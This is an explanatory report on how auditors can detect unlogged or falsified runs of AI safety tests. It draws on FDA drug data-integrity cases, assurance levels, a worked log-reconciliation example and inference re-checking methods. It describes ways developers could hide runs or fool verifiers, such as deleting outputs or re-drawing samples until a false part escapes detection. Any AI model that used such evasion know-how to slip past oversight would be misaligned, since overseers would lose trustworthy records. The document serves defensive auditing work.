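A run also leaves traces in records that people keep for other reasons. A *job scheduler*, the software that assigns chips to waiting programs, lists when each program started and stopped. Some harnesses send the model's answers to another company's model for grading, and that company bills for the requests. Eleven logged runs of 200 questions need 2,200 grading requests, so a bill for 2,400 suggests a twelfth run. The extra 200 could also be retries after network failures. The dates would help distinguish the two, because 200 requests within an hour on a day without a logged run are hard to explain as retries.

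| Record | Who writes it | Trace of an unlogged run | How the run could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | the developer's software | a job with no matching log entry | someone edits the log or bypasses the scheduler |
| Cloud invoice | the cloud company | extra hours of chip time | the developer owns the servers |
| Grading bill | the company that runs the grading model | extra graded answers | the developer grades the answers itself |
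| Staff testimony | employees | a first-hand account | few people know, or they are afraid to speak |

The developer can edit the scheduler's log, so it is not a fully independent record. It is still useful because anyone hiding a run has to make several records agree, and different departments may keep those records. The developer could also send the verifier a hash of the log every night, before knowing which entries will be embarrassing.

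A verifier should check these records against the evaluation log to find unlogged runs, and the log against the records to find invented ones. If a developer refuses without a good reason to hand over such records, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. They also recommend protected channels for employees who want to report wrongdoing, and rewards for those who do.

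### How drug inspectors find unreported tests

Drug regulators have long made this kind of comparison. A manufacturer tests its own batches of medicine and may lose a whole batch if a test fails. Laboratories often use a *chromatograph*, an instrument that separates a sample into its ingredients and measures each one. Every measurement starts with an injection of the sample, and the instrument's software saves the result in a file. An analyst who dislikes a result can inject again and report the second result instead. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it.

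Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, did this routinely. Inspectors visited between May and July 2005. Their record (FDA, 2005) describes failing results that were in the laboratory's electronic files but not in its notebooks or reports. The percentages below are shares of the intended amount.

| Product | What the laboratory measured | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
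| Atenolol, for high blood pressure | drug released by one tablet | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin, for chest pain | drug content | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Propoxyphene with acetaminophen, a painkiller | propoxyphene in one sample of the mixture | 238.5% | 103.2% |

According to the FDA, staff had swapped vials, changed the recorded weights of samples, and cut and pasted printouts to make the injections appear to be in sequence. The laboratory's own rules required analysts to write down the number of retests before starting them, much as a developer would record the number of runs in a timestamped plan. For at least one batch, nobody had done so. The list of notebooks issued to staff had large gaps in its numbering. The company recalled all 3,184 batches of its drugs and withdrew at least five applications for approval.

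*Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (Pink Sheet, 2007) reports that six former quality-control employees later pleaded guilty. Their plea agreements described something the files could not show, a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company". The Department of Justice alleged in its charges against one employee that the conspiracy began in about 1999. If that is right, the evidence was on the company's computers for up to six years before inspectors compared it with the reports.

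Similar cases still occur. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) concerns Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Illinois whose analysts made "trial injections" of real samples. One trial injection gave a result outside the permitted range. The analyst later repeated the injection, got a passing result and reported only that. One of the company's written procedures required a trial injection before each sequence and excluded it from the raw data. Analysts could also delete data, and inspectors found several deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin.

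At Ava, inspectors also found the opposite mismatch. An infrared instrument's automatic log showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, although the laboratory's records listed tests on it then. Someone may have invented the tests, or the log may have failed; an analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed. A verifier who finds a logged evaluation with no matching job would likewise not know whether the evaluation was invented or the job record was lost.

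FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-101* (2026) describes a failing result that was missing from a batch record at Shimoga Chemicals, an Indian manufacturer. The record contained a different result, and the batch went to the US. The company had documented no investigations of failed or unusual results in at least two years. An evaluation log with hundreds of runs and no crashes is similarly suspicious.

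### What carries over to AI tests

FDA's guidance contains close equivalents of the rules for logging runs. Laboratories should save data after each injection, including incomplete and aborted ones, instead of waiting for the end of a set. They may reject a result for a sound scientific reason, but the original result and the explanation stay in the record. If they issue numbered forms, they should account for every one. The people who can alter a computer system's files should be independent of the people responsible for their contents. Because inspectors know that the official record may be incomplete, they routinely ask for other documents, such as shipping records, to reconstruct what happened.

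Drug inspectors have two advantages that verifiers of AI tests usually lack. First, they can legally enter a factory and copy its electronic records, whereas most AI auditors see only what the developer agrees to show them. Second, laboratory instruments automatically record each sample injection, in software that the laboratory normally buys from someone else. An AI developer often writes its own test harness and controls its own scheduler, and its chips process a safety test the same way as a customer conversation.

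The drug cases also show that this method can succeed without cryptography if the people hiding results are careless. Able's staff forged the notebooks but left the original files in place. An AI developer that prepared for an inspection could delete such files properly, and a hash of the scheduler's log held by the verifier would then be the only sign that the files had existed.

### Four levels of assurance

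Brundage and colleagues combine many of these methods in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI models, so they could benefit from more auditing. The costs and dates in this table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Main evidence | Can detect | Would miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
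|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | the auditor's private tests, some company documents | dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | already possible |
| 2, moderate | repeats of some internal tests, samples of logs, records of chip use, interviews | carelessness, favourable results picked from many | long-running concealment, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
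| 3, high | access to all systems, continuous monitoring, compute accounting | most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties | several million dollars a year | perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | attested hardware, surprise inspections, rewards for informants | small hidden training runs and other jobs, selective disclosure | entirely new tricks, unknown flaws in cryptography | several million dollars a year | perhaps late 2027 |

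The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment starts soon. The researchers considered level 4 infeasible when they wrote. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

An auditor looking for unlogged runs would gain most from level 2, which involves repeating some of the developer's tests and allows the auditor to compare the reported runs with logs and records of chip use, much as the inspectors did at Able. The framework says level 2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. This may understate what level 2 can catch, because Able's staff were deceiving everyone and a comparison of records still exposed them. Level 3 adds less for this purpose than its price suggests, because its compute accounting is designed to detect large training runs and a safety test is far too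 small to show up. Level 4 is meant to catch small jobs as well, which would require the kind of detailed evidence that MIRI's taps are supposed to collect.

The scale first includes cryptographic logs at level 3, where auditors receive logs and records of compute use whose origin they can verify cryptographically. At level 4, tamper-evident logging covers the company's whole infrastructure and relies on open-source software that has been mathematically proved correct. Developers have good reason to start earlier with their evaluation logs, because an auditor who arrives in 2028 can't retroactively timestamp tests from 2026. Hashing a few hundred runs and sending the hashes to an outsider takes little work.

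## Checking a submitted record step by step

Even an honestly kept record of several hundred runs will contain mismatches, because machines fail, clocks fall out of sync and engineers restart things. The verifier has to trace each mismatch to its cause or, if they can't find it, decide what the record still supports.

In this invented example, a developer tests one model for a dangerous ability in March. The test has 200 questions, a run takes about 40 minutes, and the developer must add safeguards if the model scores 50% or more. The developer plans 20 runs with each of 20 sets of instructions. It rents its chips from a cloud company, which runs the scheduler and sends the scheduler's record directly to the verifier. The developer supplies everything else, and claims that the log contains every run and that no run reached 50%.

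| Record | Who writes it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamped plan | the developer | 400 runs |
| Start entries in the log | the developer's harness | 412 |
| Outcome entries in the log | the developer's harness | 405 |
| Scheduler record | the cloud company | 419 jobs |

### Scope, plan and tree heads

Zhao advises auditors to agree with the company on the decision rule before they examine any records. Otherwise either side could change the standard after seeing the mismatches.

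The *scope* is every run of test T, version 2, on one model, with any instructions, from 1 to 31 March in California time. The verifier compares the model hash in all 412 start entries with the hash of the model that customers use, and they match. If they didn't, the developer would have to explain why. It might have compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, or trained it a little more. In either case, even a complete record would describe a different model from the one customers use.

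The *plan* has timestamps from two authorities, both dated 26 February. The public registry lists it as the developer's plan 31 and shows that the developer filed plan 32 on the same day. The developer opens plan 32 to the verifier in confidence. Plan 32 covers a different test, so the developer wasn't choosing between two plans for this test.

The verifier holds a witnessed *tree head* from 28 February, when the log had 10,240 entries, and now receives one from 31 March, when it had 15,600. A consistency proof shows that the developer added entries without changing or removing earlier ones. The developer opens all 5,360 new entries, so it can't hide a logged run by mislabeling its entries. The new entries include the 412 starts, the 405 outcomes, the running scores that this harness logs every 20 questions, and entries for other tests.

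For 406 of the starts, the witnesses signed before the harness sent the first question. For the other six, on the night of 9 March, they signed two hours after the jobs had finished. A broken connection would cause this delay, but so would a developer waiting to see the scores before committing to them. The developer must explain the delay, and the witnesses can confirm whether they were reachable. The scheduler record lists exactly six jobs in those hours, so the developer didn't pick six good runs from a larger number, at least not on those machines. The verifier should not have approved the harness setting that let runs continue if the witnesses didn't answer within a minute.

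### Numbering, outcomes and attestations

The run numbers go from 1 to 413, but 206 is missing. The developer can't have deleted it from the witnessed log, because the consistency proof would have failed. Either the harness assigned the number but failed to write the entry, or somebody stopped it from writing the entry. Runs 205 and 207 started at 13:12 and 15:02 on 17 March. The verifier records the gap and continues checking the record.

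The log has 12 more starts than the plan has runs. The plan allows one restart after a machine failure, and the log contains 9 crashes, each followed by a restart. The other 3 restarts followed runs with no outcome.

The 405 outcomes are 391 successes, 2 failures, 9 crashes and 3 aborts. Each names a different start, which leaves seven starts open. All seven are well past the plan's limit of six hours, so the verifier counts them as aborts:

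412 = 391 + 2 + 9 + (3 + 7)

It still needs to know what happened to them, and the scheduler record gives an end time for each job.

- Three stopped in the same second on 12 March, when a rack of servers lost power. The harness lost power too, so it couldn't log a crash. These are the three that the developer restarted.
- Somebody cancelled two others after 31 and 36 minutes. The last running scores in the log are 53 out of 140 and 66 out of 160. To reach 50%, the second run would have needed 34 of the remaining 40 questions, so a looming bad result is an unlikely motive. The engineer who cancelled them should say why.
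- Two ran for the usual 40 minutes and ended normally. These need the most attention because a final score probably existed. The last running scores are 70 and 77 out of 180. Even with all 20 remaining questions right, the totals would be 90 and 97 out of 200, so both runs stayed below 50%. The developer must still hand over the transcripts.

Without the running scores, the verifier would have had to take the developer's word for all four of the runs that nobody restarted.

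The 393 runs that ended in success or failure should each have an *attestation* report. The verifier's software checks each report and compares its model, test, run number and score with the log. It finds no problems with 389 of them, but the other four come from a processor with outdated firmware. The cloud company installs the firmware, so it has to explain why it is out of date. The company may have missed an update, but a forger would also look for old firmware. The verifier adds these four runs to the list for re-running.

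### Reconciling the log with the scheduler

The scheduler lists seven more jobs than the log has starts. Seven starts in the log have no outcome, but these are separate from the extra jobs because each has a matching job in the scheduler's list. The verifier matches the two lists using the scheduler's job number in each start entry. It finds 409 matching pairs, three starts with no job, and ten jobs with no start. The difference of seven between the totals therefore understates the number of jobs missing from the log.

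The three starts date from the evening of 31 March in California. The scheduler uses universal time (UTC), and the cloud company's file for March ended at midnight UTC, which was 5 p.m. in California. The company sends the records for the missing seven hours, and they include the three jobs. If the jobs had been missing, the developer would have had to show that it hadn't invented the runs or performed them on other machines.

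| Jobs without a start entry | What the scheduler record shows | Explanation | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | early on 1 March UTC, still 28 February in California | pilot runs before the period began | the developer, from its list of pilots |
| 4 | stopped within ten seconds | the machine failed before the harness had loaded | the cloud company, from its fault codes |
| 3 | ran for five minutes | another test, submitted under the wrong project name | the verifier, from the start entries for that test |
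| 1 | 17 March, 14:06 to 14:47 | none confirmed | the developer |

After correction for clock differences, the cloud company's records include 420 jobs in the period. Of these, 412 match the log, seven were not runs of this test, and one is unaccounted for.

That job lasted as long as a full run and falls in the gap where run 206 should be. The developer says an engineer was measuring the model's speed and deleted the output. This is possible, but a speed measurement wouldn't normally use up a run number. The harness might also have failed to reach the logging service and continued the test.

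Cankaya calls for a procedure for resolving mismatches that would demand more disclosure at each step. Here the verifier could ask for a written explanation, then the engineer's command history, then records held by other companies. A bill from an outside grading company for 200 answers during those 41 minutes would disprove the developer's explanation. But this developer grades its own answers, so there is no bill. The command history no longer exists either, so the inquiry ends without resolving the mismatch.

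### Why sampling the jobs is not enough

Auditors often check a random sample. If a share *f* of the independently recorded jobs is missing from the log, the probability that *s* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 2% of jobs are missing from the record, a verifier who makes 150 checks at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing job. If one job in 1,000 is missing, the chance falls to 14%, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

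The formula assumes a long list. The verifier does slightly better on a short one because it doesn't pick the same job twice. In the example, checking 150 of the 420 jobs would have had a 36% chance of including the 17 March job, so the verifier would probably have missed the most important fact in the record. Even if all 150 checks had come back clean, about eight jobs could still have been missing.

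A single missing safety run may be the only one that crossed the threshold, so small gaps matter more here than in a financial audit, where a few lost invoices rarely change the overall picture. A laptop can match two lists of 50,000 job numbers in about a second, so there is no reason to sample them. People then need to look only at the unmatched lines, of which there were 13 in this case. Sampling makes sense when each check takes substantial work, such as reading a transcript or running the model again.

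### Re-running logged answers

An attestation identifies the model only if the hardware is sound. The verifier can also load the weights whose hash is in the plan, in an environment both sides accept, and test whether they would have produced the logged answers. This test can reveal a substituted model or an edited transcript, but not a missing run.

Even an honest developer's record will usually fail a check that asks the same questions again and compares the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt run 1,000 times, although the software always picked the most likely token.

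The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and so does adding 0.004 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. The order of the additions can differ from one run to the next. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may change too.

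Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by following the logged text instead of generating new text:

1. The verifier feeds the question and the logged answer to the model in one pass. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer.
2. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the seed determines a random amount to add to each score. The token with the highest total wins.
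3. The verifier subtracts the logged token's total from the winner's total. The gap is zero if they are the same token.
4. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with gaps from runs that it knows to be honest.

For example, if the winning token has a total of 5.3, rounding could easily explain a logged token with a total of 5.2, but not one with a total of 2.1. In their experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed.

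The tests covered three open models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters and measured how well the method separates honest from altered settings when it flags at most 1% of honest batches.

| Change to the model's settings | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | about 300 |
| wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| working memory stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
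| slightly more randomness (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | a few thousand on matching hardware |

When the honest runs came from different types of chip, the basic score could not reliably detect the last change in the 30-billion-parameter model. Scores that give more weight to rare large gaps did better. These figures may not hold for models many times larger.

In the example, the verifier re-checks 60 random runs and the four with outdated firmware. If 5% of the logged runs were false, the 60 random runs would include at least one false run about 95% of the time. The verifier should check all 200 answers in each chosen run, because a developer might have edited only a few. If the developer had altered 20 of the 200, checking only five answers would miss all the altered ones 59% of the time. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the 64 runs contain 12.8 million tokens.

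With a 1% rate of false alarms, the chance that at least one of 64 honest runs fails the check is 47%. The verifier should therefore repeat a failed check with a stricter threshold and more tokens before accusing anyone. Repeating the check won't help if the failure comes from an unrecorded difference in hardware, so the log should include the chip type and software versions.

Published error rates also need careful reading. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to catching servers that leak a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. Its abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. In 10,000 checks of honest servers, the first figure allows up to about 100 false alarms, while the second implies about one.

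Karvonen and colleagues also offer a method that compares compressed copies of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The harness has to save these copies during the run. The copies show only that the activity matches the text, a limitation that Rinberg and colleagues point out in similar methods. A developer could write any answer, feed it to the right model and save the matching activity. For an evaluation log, the slower comparison with a seed from the verifier is better evidence.

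Exact repetition would remove the need for statistics. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that controls the hardware and software so tightly that every honest repetition gives identical output, so any difference exposes an error or cheating. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, achieved exact matches without slowing the original run, and reproduced one type of Nvidia chip's results on another type by imitating the first chip's rounding in software. This method needs a detailed record of the original set-up, and the software must avoid certain operations whose order can't be fixed. For developers that can't meet such conditions, *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a statistical check that measures how far an answer departs from an idealised calculation without rounding errors.

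Karvonen and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge proof system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a run of 200,000 tokens would take nearly 17 years. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work: the developer commits to the whole calculation, then proves only a few randomly chosen parts. In its test on a 70-billion-parameter model, three samples would catch a single false part only 1.86% of the time. If half the parts were false, as they might be after a crude substitution, three samples would catch at least one about 88% of the time.

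The developer must not be able to influence the choice of samples. In an experiment with GPT-2, changing a false commitment and drawing a new sample took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so a forger could try about 80 times a second until the sample missed the false part. The same risk applies when choosing runs to re-check, so the verifier should supply the random number that selects them, and only after the developer has committed to the log.

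### Reaching a verdict

If all 64 runs pass, the verifier can give each claim one of Zhao's three verdicts: *supported*, *contradicted* or *undecidable*. A claim is supported only if the evidence covers everything in scope and all of it conforms. If a claim is undecidable, the verifier must name the record that would have settled it.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the logged runs since the witnesses signed | supported | the proofs and signatures are valid, provided enough witnesses are honest |
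| The developer followed its plan | contradicted | people stopped five runs early, and the plan required all 200 questions |
| The log contains every run in scope | undecidable | no record shows what ran on 17 March from 14:06 to 14:47 |
| No run in scope reached 50% | undecidable | the unexplained job may have been a run, and its score is unknown |

The developer certainly breached its own plan, but this is not very alarming. The gap on 17 March could matter much more, though it is uncertain. A report with only an overall verdict would hide this difference.

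Zhao would also record the deleted output as a failure of record-keeping, separate from the verdict. A developer can avoid a "contradicted" verdict by deleting a file. To keep the developer from benefiting, the plan can state that any unexplained job as long as a full run will count as a run over the threshold. The verdict on the facts would still be "undecidable", but the developer would have to add the safeguards.

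The verifier could sign this statement:

> The cloud company recorded 420 jobs for this project from 1 to 31 March, California time. Of these, 412 correspond to runs in the developer's log, seven were not runs of this test, and one, on 17 March from 14:06 to 14:47, remains unexplained. None of the 391 final scores in the log reached 50%. We did not examine computers outside the cloud company's record.

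This statement is much weaker than "independent auditors confirmed that the testing record is complete", which a press office would prefer to publish. The contract should therefore require the developer to publish the statement in full or not at all.

### A signed count and a later leak

The verifier can't vouch for computers that it never examined, but it can ask the developer to:

> From 1 to 31 March, California time, we, our affiliates and our contractors started 412 runs of test T, version 2, on this model. All of them are in our log. The officer named below searched the listed cloud accounts, scheduler records and staff reports, and found no other runs.

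Signing the count forces the developer to take a position on whether the job of 17 March was a 413th run. If an employee later produces a transcript of an unlogged run, the developer will have made a false statement, whereas without the signed count it could reply that it never claimed to list every test.

The leaked transcript has to be genuine, and re-running it against the committed weights can show that the text came from this model. The verifier holds all the log entries, so it can confirm that the run is missing. The date is harder to prove, because somebody with access to the weights could have produced the transcript in June. A cloud invoice might help. It would be better if an employee who is unsure whether to speak up had a hash of the transcript timestamped on the day of the run, which reveals nothing until they hand over the file.

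The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) would make some false counts illegal. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The prohibition would probably cover a signed count of weapons tests if the developer used it to argue that its model is safe. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has interpreted it yet. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes the prohibition as similar to those in California and New York.

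The Act exempts mistaken statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and a miscounted crash would hardly be material. The developer's statement should therefore name the systems searched. If the missing run was in a scheduler record on that list, the developer would find it harder to argue that its statement was reasonable.

For companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue threshold. If a developer thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine for a first violation would be no more than $100,000. Lost customers and public embarrassment may deter it more than the fine.

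The Act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act. They may report the suspected violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. An engineer who performs danger tests would probably be covered. Someone who only maintains the scheduler might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

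Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the annual independent audits required from 2028 have no counterpart in California or New York. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, assess the company's internal controls, and sign the results. But the audit covers compliance with the Act's safety-framework section, which doesn't require a complete record of test runs. The developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, but no equivalent rule applies to test logs.

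A developer could close this gap itself by stating in its safety framework that every run of a danger test must have a witnessed start entry. The Act requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and makes it a violation not to follow it, so an unlogged run would then breach the Act even if nobody had signed a false count. The annual auditor would also have to check for such runs.
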